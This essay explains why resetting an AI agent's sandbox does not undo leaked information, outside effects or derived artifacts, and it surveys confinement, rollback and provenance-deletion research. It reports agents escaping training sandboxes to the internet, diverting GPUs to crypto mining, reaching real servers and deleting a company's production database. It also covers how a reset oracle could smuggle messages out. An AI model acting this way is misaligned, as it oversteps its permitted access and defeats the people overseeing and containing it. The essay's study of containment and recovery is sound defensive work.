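Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) set out the underlying difficulty. In Lampson's example, a customer runs a program, the "service", that belongs to somebody else. The service has to read the customer's data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it can't pass the data on to the service's owner. Lampson called the task of constraining the service in this way the confinement problem.

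Access controls don't solve this problem, because the service is allowed to read the data and can leak it through other actions it is allowed to take. Lampson listed seven examples. The service might remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, use a temporary file, or send a message to another program. It might also signal using only the mechanism that stops two programs from using the same file at once. It might encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to see, or vary how heavily it loads the machine, which other programs can observe as a change in speed.

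Lampson sorted the ways a confined program can leak data into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill for the program's use, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. Storage includes anything the operating system keeps that one program can write and another can read, either at the same time or later. Five of his seven examples use storage.

Lampson first proposed that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it can't keep information within itself from one call to the next. A reset makes a sandbox memoryless in this sense. He then considered forbidding the program to call any other program, which would be sufficient but is impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He replaced this with a weaker rule, transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined as well, unless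 the customer trusts it.

Transitivity is probably the most useful of these ideas for an operator planning a reset. The sandbox calls a package cache, a code server, a mail service and perhaps other agents. Each must be trustworthy or part of the reset, because any that is neither can bring back what the reset removed. Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system would hold the program's visible activity to a specified pattern, slowing it down if necessary. If that is impractical, the fallback is to limit how much information gets through.

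Lampson was concerned with secrets leaking to an owner who was waiting for them. After a reset, the reader is instead a later run of the same agent, and the earlier run may have left something behind unintentionally. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry a few bits or tens of bits. A short program of 2,000 characters is about 16,000 bits, so passing it on at ten bits a bill would take 1,600 bills. A password fits through a much narrower channel than a saved tool does. For removing tools, then, storage channels matter far more than covert ones, although brief advice such as "mail everyone in one batch" needs much less room than the program.

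Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply, summarized in Purdue University lecture notes, that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones reduces performance unreasonably. An operator can reset only the stores that someone has identified, and the notes add that identifying all the objects involved is difficult. Lampson had the same worry, and doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

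### Resetting an oracle between questions

Writers on superintelligence later took up a much stricter version of the idea. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal to take an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and reset it between questions. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the variant in which the AI can only answer yes or no and its keepers reset it after every answer. The purpose is to contain a possibly dangerous system until people have established that it is safe.

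In Lampson's terms, this closes nearly every channel except one legitimate channel, which carries a single bit per question. A longer message would have to build up over many answers, each given by an AI with no memory of the others. Häggström still concludes that such an AI might in principle smuggle out a dangerous message. Whether it could do so in practice is unclear, and depends on how well it could hide that some of its answers were dishonest.

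Resetting an oracle doesn't reset the people who question it. They remember its answers, write them down and use them to choose the next question, so a record builds up outside the sandbox even though nothing inside it persists. This is unavoidable because an oracle would be useless if nobody kept its answers. A tool-writing agent works very differently from an oracle. It produces whole programs and messages, which its harness normally stores.

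### Traces that later agents find

A clear case of leakage between separate runs comes from BrowseComp, a test in which agents answer hard research questions by searching the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, an independent commentary on a finding that Anthropic published in 2026, describes how it happened. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a lasting page, with the query in its address, and search engines can index these pages. As agents took the test repeatedly, their queries left fragments of their work on the public web. Even a fragment without the answer may show an earlier agent's guess, or how that agent broke the question into parts, and a later agent that finds it may take it into account.

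The commentary compares this to stigmergy, the biologists' term for animals coordinating through traces they leave in a shared environment. No agent has to intend this, because searching is an ordinary part of the task. Giving every agent a new sandbox wouldn't prevent it, since the traces are on websites that neither the agents nor the testers run.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the clean-up. An improved detection system looked for "unintended solutions", cases in which a model had reached the answer by some route other than the intended research. In the best single-agent set-up, it found three that the original system had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent set-up, the detection system found eleven. Anthropic blocklisted the leaking sources and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them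 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Both corrections come to three answers, or 0.24 percentage points. The leaks hardly changed the result, though the figures cover unintended solutions of every kind and don't show how many involved traces from earlier agents. The blocklist only keeps agents that use it from reading the pages. The pages are still on the web for other agents, and new runs can produce more.

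Isolated tasks can also affect each other within one company's systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that when the company had its strongest models attack its training environment to find weaknesses, the findings included communication across isolated tasks.

Another kind of leftover spreads by copying. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes an OpenAI report on text that causes an agent to repeat it in its output, where it can do the same to the next agent that reads it. This occurred in simulated environments, and OpenAI observed no effects in the real world. If this happened among deployed agents, resetting one would accomplish little while others still had copies to pass on.

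### When the behaviour is in the model

In all these cases, something outside the sandbox kept the information. In training, the model itself can carry a behaviour from one sandbox to the next because its weights change as it learns from each attempt. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a model for coding agents, and reports unplanned network activity during its training.

The first sign was a burst of alerts early one morning from the firewall at Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers. They included alerts about attempts to reach the company's internal network and about traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration error or a break-in. But the violations recurred over several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

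The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs also showed the model starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one case the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an address outside the company. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. The tasks didn't ask for or require any of this, and the team attributes it to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things out and receives rewards. The evidence is fairly direct because it includes the model's own tool calls as well as the match in timing.

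The main thing that survived here was the model's tendency to do it again. The diverted computing time was lost, and the makers mention higher costs and legal and reputational exposure. Clean-up went well beyond the machines. The team gathered the logs from its whole dataset, sorted the incidents into categories, and used them to build tasks with hidden security pitfalls, along with example solutions that avoid them, to train the model to choose the safe course. A new sandbox would have stopped a mining program running in the old one, but the next episode would have used the same model, or a slightly more trained one.

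In a similar case in September 2026, an OpenAI model was training on a search task with its web traffic directed to a stored, offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September the model reached the public internet and used a public chatbot service. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI stopped the run and added blocks at two independent layers. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further, according to IANS. In its post of 23 October, OpenAI described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

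OpenAI attributed the pause to an assumption that had turned out to be false. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in its report, as quoted by IANS. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the announcement, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

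OpenAI also decided to begin a new training run rather than restart the affected one. 北京商报 notes that the training already penalized escapes of this kind, but the new run would add more measures to keep the model to its task. This is a far wider reset than replacing a sandbox, because it discards everything the model learned in the affected run. But it does not affect whatever the agent typed into the chatbot, which would have gone to the chatbot's operator.

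The later changes focus on keeping effects from leaving the sandbox. In October OpenAI said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links this change to a series of incidents. An offline copy of the web would also prevent the kind of leakage seen with BrowseComp, as long as agents can't alter the copy or the operator restores it between tasks.

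By November, training jobs stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. In September, the alert alone took up to 15 minutes. Stopping quickly limits what gets out after detection but doesn't recover what had already left.

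### Effects on other people's systems

Sometimes the people affected don't know anything has happened. In July and August 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents, according to 北京商报. A configuration error at an outside testing partner had left the test environments connected to the internet, and models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 had gained access to real servers. One result was a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Neither of the two affected companies had noticed until Anthropic told them.

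The incidents were rare, at three in 141,000 runs, but resetting the test machines would not have removed the package from the registry or undone the consequences for the two companies. If the reset had also deleted the records of the runs, it could have hidden the problem. Logs can be the only evidence of what an earlier run did, but a later run might also get an unwanted tool from them, so an operator has reason to keep them where agents can't read them rather than delete them. In response to the incidents, Anthropic also froze the configuration of some training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work.

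The damage that survives a reset can also be missing data. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A hosting company, Railway, held the database, so resetting the agent's environment would not have restored any of the data.

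PocketOS did get its data back. Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in and had the data restored within 30 minutes, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Cooper confirmed this. Railway keeps disaster backups in addition to the backups its users can see, and those had survived. But the 30 minutes count only from when Cooper and Crane got in touch, and Crane's own account of the incident covers 30 hours. For most of that time PocketOS had lost both its data and its own backups, and recovery depended on a copy that only Railway could restore.

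An operator therefore wants the clean-up to reach every copy of an unwanted tool, but wants at least one backup of the data kept where the agent can't reach it. Crane mainly called for a safeguard before deletion: "Destructive operations must require confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent." Crane wrote that an authenticated request was enough to destroy a production system. The agent had a credential that Railway accepted, and a new sandbox would not have invalidated it.

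## Can effects outside the sandbox be undone?

Neither a rollback nor a reset reverses effects outside the sandbox. Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) note that a printer cannot take back a character it has printed and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed out. An operator can sometimes offset such an effect with a further action, or stop a restored agent from repeating it, but both usually depend on what the outside service allows.

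### The output commit problem

The survey covers programs that exchange messages and save checkpoints. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. B now has a message that A never sent, according to A's restored state. This combination could not occur in a run without a failure, so B also has to roll back, to a point before the message arrived. If B has since sent a message to C, C has to roll back too. In the worst case, the rollbacks spread until every program is back where it started, which is called the domino effect.

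Every recipient within such a system can roll back, but the outside world can't. So before the system releases any output, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem. The system can save a checkpoint before each output, or it can log every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, so that after a crash it can start from an older checkpoint and repeat its steps exactly. Either way, the recovered system still has a record of what it sent, but outputs may have to wait while the system saves the checkpoint or log.

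These solutions are meant for crashes, and they ensure that the system never ends up in a state from before the last thing it sent. But to remove a tool, an operator has to return the agent to a state from before it wrote the tool, and therefore before it sent anything with it. It is also hard to make an agent repeat its steps exactly, because its model may answer differently after a restore.

### Sagas and compensation

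Database designers had a related problem with jobs that take hours. A database transaction normally either completes or leaves no trace, and the database ensures this partly by keeping other users away from the unfinished data. Doing so for hours would hold up everyone else. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction C₁, C₂, and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

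T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensation leaves things in an acceptable state, which may not be the original one. For example, a travel agency's software books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds no hire cars available. It compensates by cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The customer has no bookings, as before, but may have paid a cancellation fee, and another traveller may have booked elsewhere because the flight looked full.

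Researchers have adapted sagas to language-model agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SagaLLM, which plans the compensating actions along with the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. A language model writes the recovery logic, so the compensation can contain mistakes too.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. Apart from actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, there are three classes.

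| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action undoes the effect exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves an acceptable result | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

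These definitions imply that some costs are unavoidable once the agent has acted, however well it plans. Zhai and colleagues write, "An agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility." Lowering those costs requires changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancellation function to a service or leaving irreversible steps until last.

It is harder to decide which class an action belongs to. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterward. Both classifications are reasonable because they concern different effects of the same email. A correction can replace a wrong delivery date, but if the email revealed a customer's address,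 the recipient still knows it. Disclosure is the clearest irreversible case, since restoring a backup of the sender's system doesn't change what other people have learned.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, the agent or person restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A checkpoint meets only the first requirement, and only for the state it covers.

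An apparently reversible action can become harder to undo with time. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tools edit files and databases, made further changes, and then tried several ways to undo the agent's edits. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what someone else had written since. Dropping a table that the agent had created could delete a row that another user had added, while leaving the database looking as it had before the agent acted. A procedure that merged the changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

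To see how common each class is, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read, and 115 of the other 203 in the highest class, which is irreversible. These are draft labels, and the count doesn't measure how often agents use each tool. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 of the tools with suggestions from an AI assistant and settled on ratings for 148. He agreed with the draft on only 75 and moved 67 of the other 73 to a higher class. The draft may therefore be too lenient, although the two sets of ratings also rest on different assumptions about who might see a change.

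### Why a restored agent repeats itself

After a rollback, an agent may repeat an external action because it has no record of having done it. The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the client attaches to a request. The server stores the keys it has handled, and if a request arrives with one of them, it returns the earlier result without repeating the action. A client that never received a confirmation can therefore safely retry with the same key.

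This works only if the second request carries the same key as the first. An ordinary program can save the key and reuse it, but an agent may write a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 under a reference it made up. After a crash, the framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference, the bank treats this as a separate transfer, and the recipient gets $1,000 in total. Even on its most predictable setting, the model may not produce the same text again, because rounding in the graphics processors can change the output.

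In a test with simulated services, Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test used one model and placed checkpoints just before the irreversible step, so it shows that the restore caused the duplicates but not how often they happen in practice. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or stale tool effects in all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an external action would happen exactly once.

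Rollback can also bring back permissions. If an agent receives a single-use approval, uses it and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, it holds the approval again with no record of having used it. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a server that kept its own list of used approvals refused every reuse. As with duplicate payments, the protection worked because the rollback did not change the server's record.

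Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a similar record between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log of irreversible actions. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the earlier result back. If it meant something different, such as a payment to another person, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They have not yet built or tested this system, and the model doing the comparison could also make mistakes.

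### UndoBench

An agent can also lose track of what it has done if the connection fails after a server carries out a request but before the confirmation arrives. As after a rollback, the agent must then decide whether to repeat the request without knowing if it succeeded. Repeating it may perform the action twice, and not repeating it may mean the action never happens.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover when software drops a confirmation after the server has made the change. Each task was run in pairs with the same starting conditions, once with this fault and once without it. Pairing separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task anyway. The main experiment used twelve tasks on simulated services, such as renewing a subscription, transferring money or changing a database's structure. It combined them with two models, two agent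 frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 repetitions, giving 2,880 pairs.

The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. Among the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7%. Recovery meant finishing the task with every required effect and no duplicates. With plain retry, which repeats a failed request up to three times, 53.3% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect. Idempotency keys lowered this only to 45.4%. With a restricted version of EvoUndo that kept a log on the agent's side, the rate was 51.7%.

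The keys did so little because most servers ignored them. Only three of the twelve tasks used a server that checked for repeated keys, and on those the agents always recovered without duplicates. Three more tasks were safe for other reasons, such as a database that would not apply the same change twice. The remaining six had no protection. On five, every run with keys produced a duplicate, and on the sixth, 45% did. Plain retry produced duplicates in 60% of runs on one payment task and 35% on another. The keys eliminated those duplicates, which accounts for the entire 76-run difference between the two methods.

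Both models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, were very small by current standards. Sah and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The commercial models succeeded in 79.2% of the normal runs, about as often as the small ones, but recovered less often.

| Method | Recovery, small Llama models | Recovery, commercial models |
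|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Keys, where the server supports them | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| Keys supported by every server | not tested | 97.2% |

Plain retry led to duplicates in 65.6% of Gemini's runs and 51.3% of GLM's. A stronger model might check what had happened more often before trying again, but plain retry gives it little chance to do so because it just repeats failed requests. When every server supported keys, there were no duplicates. The agents failed in 21 of the 762 runs that counted, mostly because the model returned an empty or invalid response before it had called any tool.

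Twelve tasks are too few to measure the average benefit of keys precisely. For the small models, the plausible gain in recovery ranged from nothing to 24 percentage points. The result for keys on every server is much clearer, but it depends on how the experiment made its keys. The software calculated each key from the task, the tool's name and the exact contents of the request. An agent that repeated its request word for word got the same key, but one that reworded an email after a rollback would get a different one.

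With the commercial models, plain retry recovered in 78.4% of cases when the connection failed before the server had changed anything, and in 21.5% when it failed afterwards. The hardest failures came partway through a change with several parts. On four such tasks, neither plain retry nor the standard keys ever recovered. A method that checked the state of the service before retrying recovered in 25.9% of cases. All of these recoveries were on one cloud task where the agent could see which part was already done. On the other three tasks, the agent either couldn't see the half-finished state or couldn't repair it.

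### Recording an action before or after doing it

Wu and colleagues tested whether changing when an agent's software records an action could prevent duplicates. Their 96 workflows made payments, sent messages, or created and changed resources. In one version, the software performed the action before recording it in a checkpoint, and in the other it recorded the action first. The researchers caused a failure between the two steps and resumed from the latest checkpoint.

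| External action | Workflows | Failed when recorded after | Failed when recorded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

If the agent records a payment after making it, a failure between the two steps leaves no record, so the agent pays again. If it records the payment first, a failure between the steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened, so the agent skips it. The failure rates are high because the researchers placed every failure between these two steps, where a real system would fail far less often.

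Whether the software records an action before or after taking it, a failure can always come between the two steps, because the action and the record are changes to two separate systems. If the software records actions afterwards and the latest checkpoint has no record of a payment, the failure may have come just before the payment or just after it. The checkpoint is identical in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it whether the payment was made. If the software records first, a checkpoint that lists the payment is ambiguous in the same way.

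The agent's software can resolve this only if the other system recognizes repeated requests, shares a transaction with it, or keeps a lasting record of effects that it can consult. Without any of these, an operator can still choose which mistake to risk. For a bulk email, skipping a customer is probably better than writing to them twice, which favours recording each email before sending it. For an urgent safety notice, a duplicate would be better than an omission, which favours sending first.

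### Systems built to undo

Some systems deal with these limits by controlling what happens between an action and its effect on the outside world. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an early example, an email store that let an operator return the whole mail server to an earlier point and repair it. The operator could then replay users' requests from a log to keep the mail and changes that had arrived since that point. The log recorded what each user had asked for, such as deleting a particular message, so the repaired server could carry out the request correctly even if the faulty one had not.

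Users had already seen the results of the original run, so the system compared what each user had seen with what the replay produced. If a message had changed or disappeared, it put a note in the user's mailbox explaining why, which is compensation in the sense of a saga. It also delayed some outputs. When the server couldn't deliver a message, it immediately notified the sender that it would keep trying, but held back the final failure notice, typically for four hours, which gave an operator time to fix the fault and deliver the message. Once the final notice had gone out, the system would not deliver the message on replay, because the sender might already have acted on the notice.

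Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply undo to AI agents that repair faults in cloud services. Their system measures how bad the situation is with a severity score

μ = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are positive weights. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest. In one of their examples, installing a faulty version of a program raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

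STRATUS's guarantee that a repair never makes things worse depends on undoing every command exactly, so the system rejects or replaces commands that have no undo. For instance, when the agent asks to delete a file, the system moves it to a backup volume instead. On 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, the version running on GPT-4o solved nine (69.2%). It solved three (23.1%) when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and two (15.4%) when it had a single attempt. The sample is small, but the gap between nine and three suggests that changes left by failed repairs interfered with later attempts.

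Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for interactions outside the cloud platform, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The severity score can also miss harm. An agent could send four hundred unwanted emails without triggering an alert, breaking a service guarantee or damaging a machine. If the score stayed the same, STRATUS would keep the changes.

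### Checking for an undo before acting

Other systems check whether an action can be undone before they let an agent take it. POLAR, the system Kang and colleagues' paper is named after, relies on a hand-written list of which tools reverse which, under what conditions, and what each reversal fails to restore. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and checks their conditions against the current database. It scores each step between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a compensation loses points for what it fails to restore, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete sequence.

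Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tests, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. In the shop tests, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there because they have effects outside the system, although the customer may have asked for them.

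The gains may not have come from looking for an inverse. In one variant for the airline, POLAR accepted only exact inverses, and since the airline's list had none, it refused nearly every change. Its score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Some of the weaker models may have done better because they were allowed to do less. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

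Asking a person to approve an irreversible action is less drastic than refusing it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their check would have asked for approval. Once an agent has read data, the check treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the check would have asked for approval every time, compared with 18 times for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 extra cases came from treating web page visits as a possible way to send data out. In 1,209 harmless runs, the check would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is nine more requests in total than under the simpler rule. A replay can't show whether people would have refused the harmful requests, or whether they would have become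 careless after approving so many harmless ones.

A hand-written list of tools also can't include the ones an agent writes later. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts unknown tools in the highest class unless the operator trusts a description supplied with them. That is safe, but the agent would need approval for every harmless program it had saved. It probably makes more sense to check the calls that leave the sandbox. An email has to pass through the mail service however the agent packages its code, so a check there applies equally to the original mailer, a copy of it and a replacement.

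### Four hundred emails, then a rollback

Suppose the online shop's operator finds that thirty of the four hundred customers who received the delay notice had opted out of email. The operator restores everything the shop controls to that morning's checkpoint, including the skill library, the agent's memory and the record of customers contacted. The shop's records now show all four hundred notices as unsent.

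The most urgent task is to keep the agent from sending the notices again. The restored agent has no reason to think the work is done, so it may send duplicates if it resumes the original request or someone repeats it. Ordinary software can prevent this by assigning each email a key based on the order number and the message's purpose, as long as the mail provider rejects repeated keys. A key based on the email's text would not work, because the agent would probably word the new notice differently. A log of sent messages could also prevent duplicates, but only if the operator keeps it outside the recovery boundary, since the rollback would otherwise erase it.

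Such a log also limits the damage if the job stops halfway. Suppose the mailer crashes after its 250th email. If it records progress only at the end, restarting it sends 250 duplicates, but if it records each email separately, only one email is in doubt. More frequent records narrow the gap in Wu and colleagues' experiment but don't close it.

The remedy for emails already sent depends on what they did. If they gave the wrong delivery date, the shop can send a correction, though that means four hundred more emails and some confusion. For the thirty customers who had opted out, a correction or an apology would be another email they had asked not to get. If a bug also showed customers each other's addresses, the shop can tell the people affected and ask everyone to delete the message, but it can't make the addresses private again. If the operator has sensibly withdrawn the agent's key for the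 mail service, staff will need another way to write to customers.

If the mail system had held every large batch for an hour, much as Brown and Patterson's held back its failure notices, the operator could have cancelled the batch by deleting it from the queue. Until the hour was up, the emails would have been a reversible change inside the shop's own systems. But somebody would have had to notice the mistake within that hour, and in the original example nobody did for more than a week.

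## Does deleting a tool remove what was derived from it?

The shop can't recall sent emails, but the operator can delete the mailer's file at any time. By the time the operator does, the agent has probably made other things from the file. A successful run becomes a skill, another skill calls that one, the harness caches the results, and a later pass condenses them into a line of advice. Deleting the original file leaves all of these in place.

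A harness can track what an agent derived from a tool by recording a provenance graph. Each saved item is a point in the graph, with an arrow to anything the agent made from it.

### Five artifacts from one run

A small version of the bulk-email case has five artifacts.

| Artifact | Made from |
|---|---|
| 1. Log of the run that sent the delay notice | (starting point) |
| 2. Mailer skill | 1 |
| 3. Reminder skill, which calls the mailer | 2 |
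| 4. Cached delivery results | 2 |
| 5. Memory summary: "for delays, mail all affected customers in one batch" | 4 |

If the operator deletes the log, one item disappears and four remain. To find everything that came from it, the operator follows the arrows and adds each new item to a set:

{1} → {1, 2} → {1, 2, 3, 4} → {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

No arrows lead out of items 3 and 5, so the search stops with five items in the set. Deleting the whole set is called a cascading deletion.

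A search that begins at the mailer finds items 2 to 5 but misses the log, because the log came before the mailer. The agent's skill-writing process could later turn the same log into a similar mailer.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that deleting one of an agent's memories leaves the memories derived from it unchanged, though these can be deleted too. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes both the message and every message the language model derived from it. Its system, DeLLM, sits between the user and the model, stores the messages itself, and uses a provenance graph to decide which ones to delete.

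### Do the leftovers still work?

An artifact that survives deletion can still reveal the deleted information. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AfterDeleteBench* with made-up secrets, such as a private code. They gave an agent a secret, had the harness build a summary of the agent's records, and then deleted the record that contained the secret. When asked one direct question, the agent, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revealed the secret in 68% of 200 cases and in 64% of 200 more cases built from unfamiliar templates. A matched agent that went through the same steps without receiving the secret never produced it.

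The summary in this test was a word-for-word copy of the records, so it was bound to contain the secret. In a second, more informative experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored a secret's three parts in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. An operator who searched the memory for the complete secret would have found nothing to delete, yet three small models still put it together in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, no model recovered the whole secret, but the models usually revealed the other two parts.

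Saleh and colleagues then made deletion follow the recorded links. The harness retired every summary made from the deleted record and, if a summary also drew on other records, rebuilt it from those alone. Recovery fell to zero. A filter that only stopped the agent from saving the secret again did not affect the first recovery, because the summary already existed.

Skills can outlast the records they were derived from. In a test of 25 tasks with one model, *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting the source records left 80% of the unwanted behaviour in place.

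### How MemoRepair cleans up

Deleting everything derived from a tool would also destroy useful work. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that takes everything affected out of use and then restores what it can. The procedure handles deletions, corrections to a source, and "migrations", in which an outside tool or interface changes.

1. Compute the affected set. Starting from the invalid items, MemoRepair follows every arrow that means "made using this". It ignores links that only connect items of similar meaning, which the agent uses for searching.
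2. Withdraw the whole set from service. This happens before any repair begins, so the agent can't retrieve a faulty item while its replacement is still in progress.
3. Find out what can be rebuilt from clean support, meaning material outside the affected set. The system can rerun a fixed calculation to replace a cached result, or write a new summary or procedure if enough clean material remains. If a skill consists of trained model weights, the system can adjust the weights. Anything else stays out.
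4. Choose which of the possible rebuilds are worth their cost.
5. Rebuild the chosen items, starting with those that others need, and validate each one. The checks cover its format, its behaviour on tasks and, for skills that chain tool calls, how it runs in a sandbox.
6. Republish the items that pass. Failed items stay withdrawn, along with anything that depends on them.

Suppose the shop's operator deletes the log of the delay notice. All five artifacts go out of service at once. The memory summary was based entirely on the cached results, so it has no clean source and stays out of service. The system might be able to write a new mailer from the shop's email policy and the mail provider's documentation, and then a new reminder skill that calls it.

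But a new mailer built from clean sources can still send bulk email, and MemoRepair's purpose is to restore useful functions. An operator who wants no bulk email at all would have to forbid that rebuild. This would also block any rebuild that requires the new mailer, so the reminder skill could return only in a form that doesn't need it.

Withdrawing affected items before repairing them roughly doubled the repair time, but without this step, every affected item stayed usable until the repairs finished.

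### Choosing what to rebuild

Step 4 is harder than it looks because some rebuilds are worthwhile only in combination. Zhao and colleagues give each candidate i a net value

pᵢ = wᵢ − λcᵢ

where wᵢ is the value of having the item back, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. The system looks for the set with the highest total, on the condition that an item may be in the set only if everything it needs is in the set too.

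Suppose a new reminder skill has a net value of 5. It needs a new mailer, which has a net value of −3 because it takes more resources to build than it is worth by itself. Their combined net value is 2, so the system should rebuild both. If the mailer's net value were −6, the total would be −1, and the system should rebuild neither.

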